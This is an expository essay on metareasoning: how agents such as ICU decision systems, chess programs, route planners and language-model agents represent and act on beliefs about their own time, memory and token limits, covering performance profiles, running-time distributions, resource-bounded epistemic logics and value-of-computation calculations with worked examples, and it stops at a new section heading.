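# Agents that reason about their own computational limits, and what happens when they are wrong about them

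## Computational limits and beliefs about them

A computational limit is a bound on the time, memory or other resources an agent can use to decide what to do. An agent here means anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a robot or a program. All real agents have such limits. Some hold beliefs about their limits and use those beliefs to decide whether to keep thinking or act on what they have so far. Computer scientists call this metareasoning, which means reasoning about which reasoning to do and when to stop.

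*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) describes a hypothetical control system monitoring an intensive-care patient whose breathing is changing fast. The system must decide whether to start a costly treatment, and the decision depends on the probability that the patient has a certain condition. It estimates this probability by drawing random samples from a model of the disease, and more samples make the estimate more precise. Suppose we add a deadline that is not in Horvitz's example. The treatment is useless unless it starts within six minutes, and five have passed. The current estimate slightly favors not treating. Should the system use the last minute to draw more samples?

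Nothing in the model of the disease settles that. The answer depends on facts about the system itself, such as how quickly its figure is settling down. Horvitz's own approach was to multiply the value of a more precise answer by a discount that shrinks as the patient waits. The product rises, peaks and falls, and the peak is the time to stop. If the patient suddenly gets worse, the discount steepens, and a cruder method that gives a rough figure early can overtake the simulation. (Horvitz drew these curves to illustrate the idea; they are not measurements.)

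The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, gives a similar example with numbers. The agent does best to compute for about 2.5 units of time and then act, and after 4.3 units it would have done better to act on its first guess immediately. We can know these numbers only because the example gives the whole curve of how well the agent does against how long it computes. According to the textbook, an agent in the middle of a problem typically does not know how much a little more reasoning would gain, and it may not know its deadline either. Any time it spends trying to work these out leaves less time for the problem.

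### What runs out

The most obvious limit is time. Memory is another, and the textbook adds numerical accuracy, since computers do not represent real numbers exactly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports George Miller's 1956 estimate that human short-term memory holds about seven items, and later estimates closer to four. What counts as an item depends on how a person groups the material. Eight unrelated words are hard to remember, but the same words paired as "yellow dog", "red apples" and so on make four items. So even someone who knew exactly how many items they could hold could not say how many words would fit without first seeing them.

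An inference can also be out of reach because it is too long, even if every step is trivial. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak asked what it would take to check 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency. There are 2^140, or about 1.4 × 10^42, ways of marking 140 statements true or false. (The encyclopedia calls these "pairs of beliefs", but there are only 9,730 pairs.) According to the encyclopedia, an ultra-fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years for the job. Even that estimate is optimistic, since the machine would have to test roughly 2 × 10^24 combinations every second.

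In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon estimated that a middle-game chess position has about 10^24 legal continuations over the next eight moves by each player. By looking only for lines that led to a clearly won position, he cut the number he had to examine to fewer than 100 in each of the two positions he tried. The sample is small, but it shows how much the computation a problem requires can depend on the method used.

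### The reasoner that never needs to think

Much of the formal theory of knowledge and choice does not allow for computational limits. In the standard logic of knowledge, an agent knows a statement if it is true in every possible world that she has not ruled out. Suppose she knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ. Then both are true in all those worlds, so ψ is too, and she therefore knows ψ. She also knows every logical truth, however long its proof, because logical truths hold in all those worlds. This property is called logical omniscience, and *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) traces it to a 1962 book by Jaakko Hintikka. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, explain why it is a problem in practice. Anyone analysing a system's security wants to describe an attacker who cannot factor a large number, but a logically omniscient attacker already knows the factors.

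Probability theory has the same requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes a 1967 example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a person is asked to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He suspected that trying to do so would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

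Defenders of idealisation compare it to physics, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Physicists begin with frictionless planes, and philosophers might likewise begin with a perfect reasoner and ask limited ones to come as close as they can. Critics reply that physicists later add friction to their models, whereas philosophers often treat their idealised results as final.

The defence has some force for consistency of belief, because a person who checks more of her beliefs does come nearer the ideal. It fails for the question of when to stop thinking in the intensive-care ward, because a logically omniscient agent gains nothing from another minute of thought and so has no stopping policy that a limited agent could approximate. A limited agent that imitated it would compute the digit of π whatever the stakes.

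### Simon, Good and the cost of thinking

In his 1955 paper, Simon tried to replace "economic man", the perfectly informed calculator of economic theory, with a chooser with the computational powers of a real organism. This approach became known as bounded rationality. Economists had usually placed the constraints on a choice in the chooser's surroundings, but Simon argued that some, such as limits on computing and running speed, lie "within the skin of the biological organism".

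Simon's best-known proposal was satisficing, which means searching until an option is good enough and then taking it. For example, a man selling his house decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer that reaches it. Simon noted that the chooser then doesn't have to estimate the cost of getting more information. In a 1953 memorandum, an earlier version of the paper with the same title, the threshold also rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are not. The seller can therefore work within his computational limits, and even adjust to them, without any beliefs about how much thinking he can do.

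The statistician I. J. Good observed in 1952 that applying the rules of rational behaviour takes time and effort. In 1971 he distinguished type I rationality, the ordinary ideal of maximizing expected utility, from type II, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), interpret this to mean that an agent is type II rational if no other combination of deliberation and resulting action would have left it better off. Doyle, in *Bounded Rationality* (1998), writes that the distinctions Simon and Good drew shaped later artificial intelligence work on the control of reasoning, including what he calls "economic decisions about reasoning". Such a decision weighs the expected gain from further thought against its cost, and the difference is the value of computation.

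Russell and Subramanian think the definition is too demanding. Finding the best course of deliberation is itself a computation, and often a harder one than the original problem. A type II chess player would examine exactly those positions that reveal the best move before time runs out, but it has no obvious way to know which those are before examining them. Good proposed a simple rule for chess that was nearly practical but, by their account, far from optimal. They propose looking for the program that does best overall on a given machine in a given environment, instead of optimising single decisions. They call this bounded optimality, and their reason for it is that "it is over programs that designers have control".

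### Having a limit and acting on a belief about it

Under bounded optimality the designer has to understand the limit. The agent need not know it exists. Three chess programs make the difference plain.

The first program searches until it finds the best move. Russell and Subramanian note that it will choose correctly but may take 10^50 times too long. Nothing in its design accounts for its computational limits. The second program's designer knows the machine and the tournament rules, so she caps the search at six moves ahead, and the program always replies in time. On a slower computer it starts losing on the clock, but the program isn't wrong about its speed, because only its designer had a belief about it. The third program reads the clock, estimates how hard the position is, and decides how long to spend on it.

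If a false clock shows an extra hour, the clock-reading program will think for longer, while the capped program will play exactly as before. From here on, an agent counts as reasoning about its limits if it has some representation of them and a change in that representation changes how much it thinks, and only such an agent can be wrong about its limits.

An agent often has no need to represent its own computational limits, because a well-chosen cap on its computation works well enough. Russell and Subramanian judge an agent by what it does and leave open whether it needs to deliberate at all, so by their standard a representation of limits is justified only if it improves the agent's behavior. It does so mainly when the designer cannot foresee the circumstances. For example, a physician can tell Horvitz's system in advance how harmful delay is for each class of patient, but not when a particular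 patient will deteriorate.

In *Metareasoning*, Cox and Raja (2008) say that the more flexible agent needs both control and monitoring of its own reasoning. Control, at its simplest, is the choice between acting and continuing to reason. Monitoring is gathering information about how the reasoning is going, and they consider it the less studied of the two. They would also like agents to have a fuller picture of themselves. They ask whether an agent could estimate how long a negotiation with its partners will take, or whether a robot footballer could notice that it plans well but is getting weak at passing, and aspire to become a coach.

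### Budget, requirement and success

An agent needs different kinds of belief to answer those questions. A *budget estimate* is its belief about how much time, memory or other resource it has left. A *requirement estimate* is its belief about how much computation it will need for a task. A *success estimate* is the probability it assigns to reaching a correct result.

Horvitz named two quantities close to those that the first two beliefs concern. He called the resources applied to a problem "allocated" and the minimum needed for a complete solution "complete", and he used the ratio of allocated to complete resources to describe how far short a computation falls. Suppose an agent believes that it has two minutes and that the problem needs four, and so puts the ratio at a half. If the ratio turns out to be a quarter, the error may be in either belief.

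Back in the ward, imagine that six minutes really do remain, that the sampling needs three, and that the system decides correctly for 90 of every 100 such patients. Any one of its estimates can be wrong while the others are right:

- The system's clock has stopped updating, and it believes that nine minutes remain. Its other beliefs stand, since three minutes of sampling fit into six as well as into nine. The error does no harm until the system plans a second check for minutes that do not exist.
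- The clock is right, but the last few patients had complicated histories and the system expects to need five minutes. It finishes early, with its usual accuracy. Had only four minutes remained, the same error would have pushed it into a cruder method for no reason.
- Both figures for time are right, but the disease model leaves out an illness that mimics this one. The system expects to be correct for 99 patients in 100. The sampling settles on a precise figure on schedule, the figure misleads more often than the system supposes, and more samples would not help.

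The examples have slack in them, and without it an error in one belief leads to errors in others. Suppose the system believes it has four minutes when it has two. It still correctly estimates that the work will take three minutes, but its confidence in the result is misplaced, because that confidence depended on finishing in time.

The estimates also come from different sources. A student in an exam can see from the clock that she has sixty seconds left, but to judge whether that is enough to find the missing step in a proof, she needs some idea of how her answers improve with time. The technical literature calls this a performance profile.

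### Language-model agents

The same questions arise for language models, whose computation can be measured in tokens. A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a common word or part of a word. The model does a broadly similar amount of computation for each token it writes, so the number of tokens roughly indicates how much computation it has done. When a model "thinks longer" about a problem, it writes more intermediate text before it answers. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once, including the instructions, any documents and its own earlier text.

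On its own, the model only produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a harness, which is software that calls the model repeatedly and carries out the actions specified in its output. For example, if the model writes a request to run a test, the harness runs the test, adds the output to the text and calls the model again. When the context window is nearly full, the harness may drop old material or replace it with a summary.

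A language model agent is limited by the space left in its context window, the total number of tokens its operator will pay for, and the time available. These run out at different rates. A ten-minute test may add only one line of text, while opening a long file can fill much of the window in a second. The model has no internal clock, so it can only guess the time or its token count unless the harness writes them into the text or gives the model a way to request them.

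The distinction between the chess programs also applies to language models. An agent merely has a limit if the operator sets a hard cap on output and the model stops in mid-sentence. The designer has dealt with the limit for the agent if the harness summarises old text whenever the context window is four-fifths full. An agent acts on beliefs about its limits if, for example, it finds a note in its context that 12,000 tokens remain, judges that rewriting a piece of software would take 30,000, and chooses a smaller repair. The note may be out of date, the rewrite might have needed only 8,000 tokens, and the smaller repair may not work.

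## How an agent can represent its own limits

An agent with 12,000 tokens left can judge that a rewrite is too big only if it has some representation of how much work the rewrite will take. Researchers who study search and decision-making have mostly used numbers, in the form of a curve or a probability distribution that relates the amount of computation to the result. Logicians have used sentences in a formal language, such as "this agent can work out A within five steps".

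An agent that represents its limits as a curve based on past problems goes wrong mainly when the next problem is unlike them. If it represents its limits as sentences instead, it can believe a false sentence or infer too much from a true one.

### Performance profiles

A performance profile, Q(t), gives the expected quality of a procedure's answer after t units of computation. For example, a delivery company's route planner might start with a rough route and keep improving it. Its engineers score each route by dividing the length of the best possible route by the length of the planner's route, so a perfect route scores 1. If the average score is 0.90 after ten seconds and 0.95 after a minute, the extra fifty seconds raise the score by 0.05 on average.

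Average solution quality doesn't show how much quality varies between routes. If the average after ten seconds is 0.90, nearly every route might score about 0.90, or half might score 1 and the other half 0.80. The difference matters if the company pays a penalty for any route below 0.85. A probabilistic profile, P(q | t), includes this variation by giving the probability of each quality q after time t.

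Once the planner is running, it can also use the quality of its current route to predict further improvement. Eric Hansen and Shlomo Zilberstein use the term "dynamic performance profile" for P(q′ | q, Δt), the probability of reaching quality q′ after a further time Δt when the current quality is q. If the planner has reached only 0.80 after ten seconds, it can look up how much routes at 0.80 usually improve in the next ten seconds, instead of relying on the average for all runs.

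To estimate a profile, engineers run the procedure on a sample of past problems and tabulate the quality of its answer at regular intervals. For the route planner, they also need the best possible route for each sample problem, which they can compute overnight. The planner doesn't have time to do this for a new problem while the driver waits, so it has to estimate its current score from something it can measure, such as how many improvements it made in the last second.

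The table applies to the next problem only if that problem resembles the sample and the machine runs at the same speed. The conditional profile also assumes that the current quality captures everything relevant about the run so far. It therefore gives the same forecast for a run that jumped to 0.80 a moment ago and one that has been stuck there for a minute.

For methods whose full curve nobody has measured, Horvitz suggested a less demanding description, a bound on how much the value of the answer can change when the available resource changes by a given amount. He reserved the word "approximation" for methods with a well-defined margin of error and called methods with uncertain performance "heuristics". Studying a heuristic well enough can turn it into an approximation without changing the method.

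### Anytime and contract algorithms

Performance profiles are most useful for procedures that produce useful results before they finish. Horvitz complained that complexity theorists usually treat a computation as worthless until it finishes. In 1988 Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term *anytime algorithm* for a procedure that returns its best answer so far whenever it is stopped. They used the profiles of several such procedures to divide limited time among them.

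Zilberstein and Stuart Russell later distinguished these interruptible procedures from *contract algorithms*. A contract algorithm receives its running time in advance and may return nothing useful if stopped earlier. For example, a route planner with a one-minute contract might spend fifty seconds building a table of travel times and only then start on the route.

A contract algorithm depends on a budget estimate in a way that an anytime algorithm does not. Horvitz wanted reasoning systems to use whatever they know about the uncertainty in their available resources. He also wanted them to do the most relevant work early, so that a small loss of time would reduce quality only slightly, which he called graceful degradation.

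Some invented numbers show what the uncertainty is worth. Suppose the driver is equally likely to leave after ten seconds or after a minute. The anytime planner scores 0.90 or 0.95, which averages 0.925. A contract planner set for a minute scores 0.98 if it gets the minute and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.49. Set for ten seconds, it scores 0.92 either way. The one-minute contract beats the anytime planner only if the chance of getting the full minute is above about 97%. (A standard construction turns contract algorithms into interruptible ones, at a price in running time.)

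The simplest profile is a flat line. Horvitz's example is a stored default rule, which is available almost immediately and never improves with more computing time. If a patient's blood pressure suddenly collapses, the rule may be more useful than any calculation, because the other methods will have produced almost nothing of value by the time the answer is needed.

### How much longer a fruitless search will take

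Some problems have no partial answers. A program looking for a proof, for example, has no answer until it finds one. The quality is 0 up to that moment and 1 afterwards, so Q(t) is the probability that the search has finished by time t. This function is the running-time distribution, F(t) = P(T ≤ t), where T is the running time.

For such a problem, the distribution is the agent's requirement estimate. Its shape determines how much longer the agent should expect to search after a period without success. The table gives the expected number of minutes remaining for three distributions, each with a mean of ten minutes.

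| Minutes already spent | Uniform from 0 to 20 | Exponential | Pareto, exponent 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 10 | 30 |

The uniform column fits someone trying a large bunch of keys one after another. Each failure rules out a key, so the expected number of remaining tries falls.

The exponential column fits someone who keeps guessing at random and forgets the earlier guesses. The probability that they are still searching after t minutes is e^(−t/10). If they are, the probability that they search for at least another s minutes is e^(−(t+s)/10) divided by e^(−t/10), which equals e^(−s/10). This doesn't depend on t, so the expected remaining time never changes.

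If search times follow a Pareto distribution, the probability that a search is still running after t minutes is (m/t)^α, where m is the shortest possible time and α is the exponent. The mean is αm/(α − 1), so with α = 1.5 a mean of ten minutes requires m to be 3 minutes 20 seconds. Once a search has lasted t minutes, its total length follows a Pareto distribution with t in place of m. The expected total is therefore αt/(α − 1), and subtracting the t minutes already spent leaves t/(α − 1). With α = 1.5 that is 2t, so after ten minutes without success, the expected remaining time is twenty minutes.

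That average owes a lot to a few extremely long searches. After ten minutes, half of the remaining searches finish within another six.

If the agent assumes an exponential distribution when the Pareto one is correct, then after half an hour it still expects ten more minutes when it should expect sixty. It could hardly detect this error from the share of past searches that lasted beyond half an hour, which is 5.0% for the exponential and 3.7% for the Pareto. The two curves differ more at shorter times, but a real procedure's short runs may not match either of them, and only the rare long runs show the shape of the tail.

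Evidence that real searches can have such tails came from Carla Gomes, Bart Selman and their colleagues in the late 1990s. One of their test problems was to complete a partly filled Latin square, a grid in which every symbol appears once in each row and column. They ran a search program repeatedly on the same square, changing only its random choices. Most runs were short and a few were enormously longer, because an unlucky early choice could lead the program into a huge region with no solution. As they added more runs, the average did not settle down. For some problems they estimated an exponent below 1, for which the mean is infinite and the formula t/(α − 1) no longer applies. (Their work also led to better schedules for abandoning a search and restarting it.)

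These results are about one kind of search program, so we can't infer the running-time distribution of a language-model agent from them. But a similar effect can arise just from mixing easy and hard problems. Suppose that half of an agent's problems take 2 minutes on average and half take 18, that running times within each group are exponentially distributed, and that the agent can't tell the groups apart. The overall average is 10 minutes. After 10 minutes without a solution, the probability that the agent has a hard problem is about 99%, and it should expect to need nearly 18 more minutes. An agent that subtracted the time spent from its original estimate would conclude that it was about to finish.

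### Reasoning that takes time

A logically omniscient agent could never run out of time while drawing conclusions. In 1990 Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis published step logic, a logic in which time passes as the agent makes inferences. Later versions are called active logic.

At each step the agent has a finite list of beliefs, one of which gives the current step. Its rules take beliefs held at one step and produce conclusions at the next, so a conclusion that needs three inferences in a row takes three steps. Suppose that at step 12 a robot believes "it is now step 12", "the door closes at step 20", "the battery is low" and "if the battery is low, go to the charger". At step 13 it concludes that it should go to the charger, and it replaces "it is now step 12" with "it is now step 13".

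The robot can derive its budget in the same way, but the derivation takes time too. It concludes from "it is now step 13" and the closing time that seven steps remain. By then it is step 14, and six remain, so the robot has to allow for the time the derivation takes.

The list of beliefs is finite, so the agent can also look back over it. If A was not on the list at step 12, the agent can conclude at step 13 that it did not know A at step 12. It cannot conclude that it will never prove A, because the proof may be a few steps away. A long proof takes a long time in step logic, but the basic rules do not let the agent predict how long.

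### What an agent can work out within n units of time

Ho's *On the Epistemic Foundations of Agent Theories* puts such forecasts into the logic itself. (Other logicians usually cite Ho Ngoc Duc as Duc.) The basic sentence is K_i^n A, which means that agent i can reliably work out A within n units of time if it chooses to. The agent must have a procedure that leads to A and be able to pick it in time. When there is only one agent, we can write K^n A.

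In Ho's logic, K^n A means that the agent can derive A within n units of time. When n is zero, the agent has A available immediately, which Ho calls explicit knowledge. If K^n A is true for some n, however large, the agent knows A implicitly. An agent that can derive A within five units can also do so within six. If it can derive both A and "A implies B", it can also derive B in some amount of time. The basic axioms don't specify that amount, even when the agent knows how long each premise takes. They also allow for an agent that knows nothing explicitly, so Ho avoids the logical omniscience of the standard theory while still treating agents as able to reason.

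The figures have to come from complexity theory, which studies how the work needed for a problem grows with its size. Ho's example is an agent that checks whether a sentence follows from its stored knowledge by trying the ways of marking the sentence's variables true or false. If the sentence has length l and the stored knowledge has size m, he estimates the time as c × P(m) × 2^l, where c reflects the agent's speed and P is a polynomial. An agent can calculate this for itself or another agent without solving the problem.

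Ho's estimate is generally too low because it ignores variables that occur only in the stored knowledge. Suppose the query is a single variable and the stored knowledge contains forty others. Ho's formula gives two combinations, but an exhaustive check has to go through up to 2^41, or about 2.2 trillion, which takes 25 days at a million a second. An agent with the formula built in would expect an answer almost at once. Using worst-case figures can just as easily make the estimate too high, since good solvers often finish far sooner than an exhaustive check would.

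Ho's later thesis, *Resource-Bounded Reasoning about Knowledge* (2001), describes how an agent might use such estimates. The agent first checks whether the problem belongs to a class whose complexity it knows. If so, it can work out whether it has time to find the best solution or should settle for a quicker method. If not, it starts a general problem solver without knowing whether it will succeed.

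Even when K^n A is true, the agent will not necessarily know A after n units of time. Ho explains that an agent that has not been asked for A has no reason to spend resources on it. For example, a student may be able to work out 17 × 24 within a minute, but if nobody asks her, she still won't know the answer a minute from now.

When an agent plans, it needs to distinguish what it can compute from what it will compute. Suppose it has five minutes left, can check a proof within three, and can test a program within four. It can do either job, but not both. If it treated each ability as a prediction, it would count on two results and get at most one. Its abilities may also change while it waits, and Ho's thesis leaves open the relation between what an agent can compute now and what it will be able to compute later.

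Complexity theory can also supply lower bounds, which show what an agent cannot work out in time. The sender of an encrypted message relies on such a bound when she expects that an eavesdropper would need too long to decrypt it.

### The cost of introspection

Standard logics of knowledge usually assume unlimited introspection, meaning that if an agent knows A, it knows that it knows A, and so on without end. Ho kept a version of this in which introspection takes time. If an agent can derive A within n units of time, then within n + 1 it can derive that it can do so. He did not find a comparable general axiom for recognising what an agent cannot derive.

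Solaki's *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Resource-Bounded Agents* gives an agent a limited capacity, represented as a list of numbers, one for each resource, such as time, memory and attention. Each rule of inference uses a set amount of each resource. An agent can apply a rule only if she has learned it and has enough of every resource left, and the amounts used are then subtracted from her capacity.

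Solaki's example uses two cards with a number on one side and a colour on the other. Alice knows that every card with an even number is red on the back. One card shows an 8, and she can infer directly that its back is red. The other card shows brown, and she has to reason backwards to infer that its number is odd, which psychological experiments suggest is harder. Suppose she has five units of time, and the first inference takes two and the second takes four (these figures are not Solaki's). She has time for either inference but not both.

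Introspection works the same way. Alice uses up units going from knowing A to knowing that she knows A, and more for each level beyond that. If each step takes one unit, the three she has left after the easy inference let her go up three levels, with none left for the cards. Solaki allows that people may always have the rules for introspection and be limited only by the accumulated effort of applying them. She leaves the choice of numbers to further work, so the logic shows how effort would limit reflection but not how much reflection a person can manage.

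*Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (Arthaud and Rinard, 2023) limits how many levels of nested knowledge an agent can reason about. "It is raining" has depth 0, "Bob knows it is raining" has depth 1, and "Carol knows that Bob knows it is raining" has depth 2. The logic includes sentences that state an agent's maximum depth, and an agent may know its own maximum exactly, partly or not at all.

Arthaud and Rinard applied this to the muddy children puzzle. Several children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the others' foreheads but not her own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone knows that she is. With two muddy children, neither knows at first. After the first silence, each can reason that if she were clean, the other would have seen no mud and answered at once, so she must be muddy. Arthaud and Rinard proved that with k muddy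 children, a child who solves the puzzle must have a depth of at least k − 1 and must know that she does.

A child can't reach the answer unless she knows that she is deep enough. The silence amounts to an announcement that nobody knows yet, which has depth 1. In this logic, an agent that is too shallow for an announcement can't tell whether it took place. So a child who is deep enough, but can't rule out being too shallow, can't rule out that she missed the announcement.

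In both Solaki's logic and Arthaud and Rinard's, whatever an agent knows is true. An agent can therefore be ignorant of its limits but cannot hold a false belief about them, although Arthaud and Rinard note that removing some axioms would give weaker versions. Ho's basic system doesn't require an agent's beliefs to be true, so an agent can explicitly believe that it can derive A within five units when it can't.

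### Predicting what a limited reasoner will believe

Much of the work on logics for limited reasoners is written from the designer's point of view. For example, *Verifying time, memory and communication bounds in systems of reasoning agents* (Alechina, Logan and colleagues, 2008) presents a way to check whether a group of agents can reach a goal if one member contributes no more than a given share of its resources. Like the capped chess program, the agents need no beliefs about their own limits.

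Alechina, Logan and colleagues (2009), in *Reasoning about Other Agents' Beliefs under Bounded Resources*, found that agents that reason about each other can ascribe beliefs to each other incorrectly. Suppose Ann knows that Ben believes both A and that A implies B. She concludes that he believes B. But Ben may be working on something else and may not have drawn that conclusion yet.

If Ben had unlimited memory and eventually made every inference, Ann's mistake would correct itself as she waited. But if he can hold only four sentences at once and overwrites A before he uses it, he may never infer B. Alechina and Logan went on to show that when agents have bounded computation and memory, nothing guarantees that they ascribe beliefs correctly, even in the limit. Their remedy is for Ann to know Ben's reasoning strategy, meaning which sentences he prefers to work on, which makes her ascriptions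 correct in the limit.

The result is about two agents, so it does not settle whether the same holds for an agent predicting its own later beliefs. The agent seems better placed than Ann, because it knows its present beliefs and uses the same reasoning strategy that its later self will use. It might predict its later beliefs by running that strategy now. Kaplan and Schubert (2000) discuss this method, called simulative reasoning, for predicting other people, in which someone imagines being in another person's position and observes what he himself would conclude. An agent simulating itself at least does not have to assume that someone else reasons as it does. Kaplan and Schubert point out that, with one exception, earlier work on the method in artificial intelligence did not state precisely when it gives all and only the correct conclusions.

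However, an agent can use a strategy without knowing what it is. Ben may have no idea which sentence he will drop next. If he tries to find out by simulation, the simulation takes up some of the four places in his memory, which changes what he has room for. His later self will also have seen things he hasn't. A guarantee of being correct in the limit is also of little use to an agent with a deadline.

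The impossibility result therefore does not automatically apply, but the condition in the remedy does seem relevant. An agent can predict its later beliefs with confidence only if it knows what it will work on and what it will forget. A language-model agent may have no knowledge of what it will forget. Suppose it notes that test 14 failed and plans to return to it later. If the harness replaces old text with a summary, whether the agent still believes in an hour that the test failed depends on what the summary includes, and the agent may never have seen the instructions for writing it.

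### What each kind of representation leaves out

Ho's sentences are closely related to the running-time distribution. Let F(n) be the probability that an agent derives A within n units of time if it tries. Then K^n A amounts to the claim that F(n) is 1, or close enough to 1 for the agent to rely on.

If "reliably" means with certainty, the logic cannot express some useful beliefs. A search with exponential or Pareto running times will almost surely succeed eventually, but F(n), the probability that it has finished by time n, never reaches 1. No sentence of the form K^n A is therefore true of it, so the agent does not know A even implicitly. A numerical agent can still believe that it has a 99% chance of finishing within the hour. It can also represent an answer that is nearly right, whereas the logic represents only whether the agent has derived A.

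The curves leave out the content of the reasoning. A profile can show that the route planner will probably score 0.95 after a minute, but not which facts it will have established by then. It does not distinguish an agent that lacks a premise from one that has the premise and needs more time. It also does not represent beliefs about beliefs, such as the sender's belief about what an eavesdropper can find out within a year, or the muddy child's belief about how deeply the others can reason.

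An agent could combine the two by attaching a probability to each of Ho's sentences. For example, it could believe that it has a 70% chance of establishing A within five minutes and a 95% chance within twenty. It would still need a source for these probabilities, and past runs would be a good one only if the next problem resembled the earlier ones.

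## Choosing between further thought and action

An agent that has probabilities for its own progress still has to decide whether to act or keep computing. It can use them to estimate the value of computation by comparing the outcome it expects if it acts now with the outcome it expects if it computes a little longer first, after accounting for the time and resources the extra computation uses.

### What another minute is worth

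*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) applies this idea to a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. She may be in respiratory failure or only in mild distress, and an automated assistant must recommend for or against a mechanical ventilator. If she is put on one unnecessarily, she risks pneumonia, and weaning her off it may take a long time. If she needs one and doesn't get it, her heart may stop.

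Here are some invented utilities for the four possible outcomes.

| | In failure | Not in failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 60 | 80 |
| No ventilator | 0 | 100 |

If p is the probability of failure, the expected utility is 80 − 20p with the ventilator and 100 − 100p without it. The two are equal at p = 0.25, so the assistant should recommend the ventilator only when p is above 0.25.

Suppose the assistant puts p at 0.20. It would recommend no ventilator, with an expected utility of 80. But it expects another minute of calculation to move the figure to either 0.05 or 0.35, with equal chances. (The two have to average 0.20, because if the assistant expected the figure to rise on average, it should have raised it already.) At 0.05 it would still recommend no ventilator, for an expected utility of 95. At 0.35 it would switch to the ventilator, for 73. The average is 84, so the extra minute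 raises expected utility by 4 points before we count the delay.

In the model that Horvitz and his colleagues used, delay harms the patient only if she is in failure. If waiting a minute lowers the utility of treating her in that case from 60 to 50, switching to the ventilator after the wait gives 69.5 and the average drops to 82.25. The net value of the computation is still positive, at 2.25, so the assistant should keep computing. The delay also raises the threshold to about 0.29, because a late ventilator does less good.

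A computation has value only if it might change what the agent does. Suppose now that another minute of computation would change the figure only to 0.16 or 0.24. The assistant would recommend no ventilator either way, so the extra precision wouldn't help, and if the delay does any harm, it would be better to act immediately.

In general, let b stand for the agent's current beliefs and U(b) for the expected utility of the action that looks best given those beliefs. A computation c will leave the agent with some new beliefs b′. If the agent acts straight afterwards, the value of c is

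VOC(c) = Σ p(b′ | b, c) U(b′) − U(b) − cost(c),

where the sum runs over all the beliefs the agent might end up with. (If delay changes the outcomes themselves, as it does for the ventilator, the cost belongs inside U(b′).) Callaway, Gul and colleagues, in *Learning to select computations* (2018), trace the rule for using such values to Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald. The agent carries out the computation with the highest value and stops when none has a positive value. Russell and Wefald's full definition also counts the later computations that c makes worthwhile.

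Most of this formula concerns the patient. The exception is p(b′ | b, c), the agent's belief about what it will believe after computing for longer.

Horvitz and his colleagues got these beliefs by measuring their own program. It kept an upper and a lower bound on the probability and narrowed the gap between them as it worked. On a medical model with 37 variables, the gap typically halved about every 36 seconds, so the assistant could expect it to be about 0.25 wide after 72 seconds. If the bounds were then 0.40 and 0.65, both would lie above the threshold in our example, and the assistant could stop before it finished the calculation. In sample cases, they found that the decision could be clear well before the program reached a final probability. However, they measured the halving time on updates with a single new piece of evidence, so the gap might narrow at a different rate for a patient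 who developed several symptoms at once.

### A complete example

Suppose an agent's answer is worth Q(t) = 100(1 − e^(−t/10)) points after t seconds of thought, and each second costs 2 points. The net value of thinking for t seconds and then answering is

V(t) = 100(1 − e^(−t/10)) − 2t.

| Seconds of thought | Quality | Cost | Net value | Points gained per further second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
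| 5 | 39.3 | 10 | 29.3 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 63.2 | 20 | 43.2 | 3.7 |
| 16.1 | 80.0 | 32.2 | 47.8 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 86.5 | 40 | 46.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 95.0 | 60 | 35.0 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 99.3 | 100 | −0.7 | 0.1 |

The last column is the rate at which quality is rising, 10e^(−t/10). The agent should keep thinking as long as this exceeds 2. It falls to 2 at t = 10 ln 5, or about 16.1 seconds. The quality is then 80, the cost is 20 ln 5, or about 32.2, and the net value is about 47.8. An agent that thought for 50 seconds would have a nearly perfect answer but a net value of about −0.7, slightly worse than if it had not thought at all.

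The agent could find this point without solving an equation by checking every second whether the next second would add more than 2 points. After 15 seconds the next one adds 2.12 points, and after 16 it adds 1.92, so the agent stops at 16 and loses almost nothing.

Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, solved the same model in general form. If quality approaches its maximum at rate k, and each second of thought reduces the net value by a fraction c of that maximum, the best stopping time is −ln(c/k)/k. In our example, k is 0.1 and c is 0.02. They kept k at 0.1 and raised c. When c rises from 0.04 to 0.08, the best stopping time falls from about 9.2 seconds to 2.2, and the net value falls from 23 to 2 on our scale of 100. Once c reaches 0.1, even the first moment of thought loses as much value as it gains, so the agent should act at once.

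Several of the numbers in the example are the agent's beliefs about itself. The 10 in the exponent represents how fast the agent improves on problems like this one. It is a requirement estimate because it implies how long the agent needs to reach a given quality, such as 23 seconds to reach 90. The 100 is the quality the agent's method would reach if it ran forever, and another agent with a worse method might level off at 70. The agent also needs to know t, the time it has already spent. Only the penalty of 2 points a second is purely a belief about the outside world.

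If there is a deadline, the agent also needs to estimate its budget. An agent that has to answer within 12 seconds should use all 12, for a net value of 45.9. If we read Q(t) as the percentage chance that the answer is correct, it is also a success estimate, and without a deadline the agent should answer when it thinks it has an 80% chance of being right. The agent's beliefs are all correct in this example. If they were wrong, it would generally stop at the wrong time.

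### When looking one step ahead is not enough

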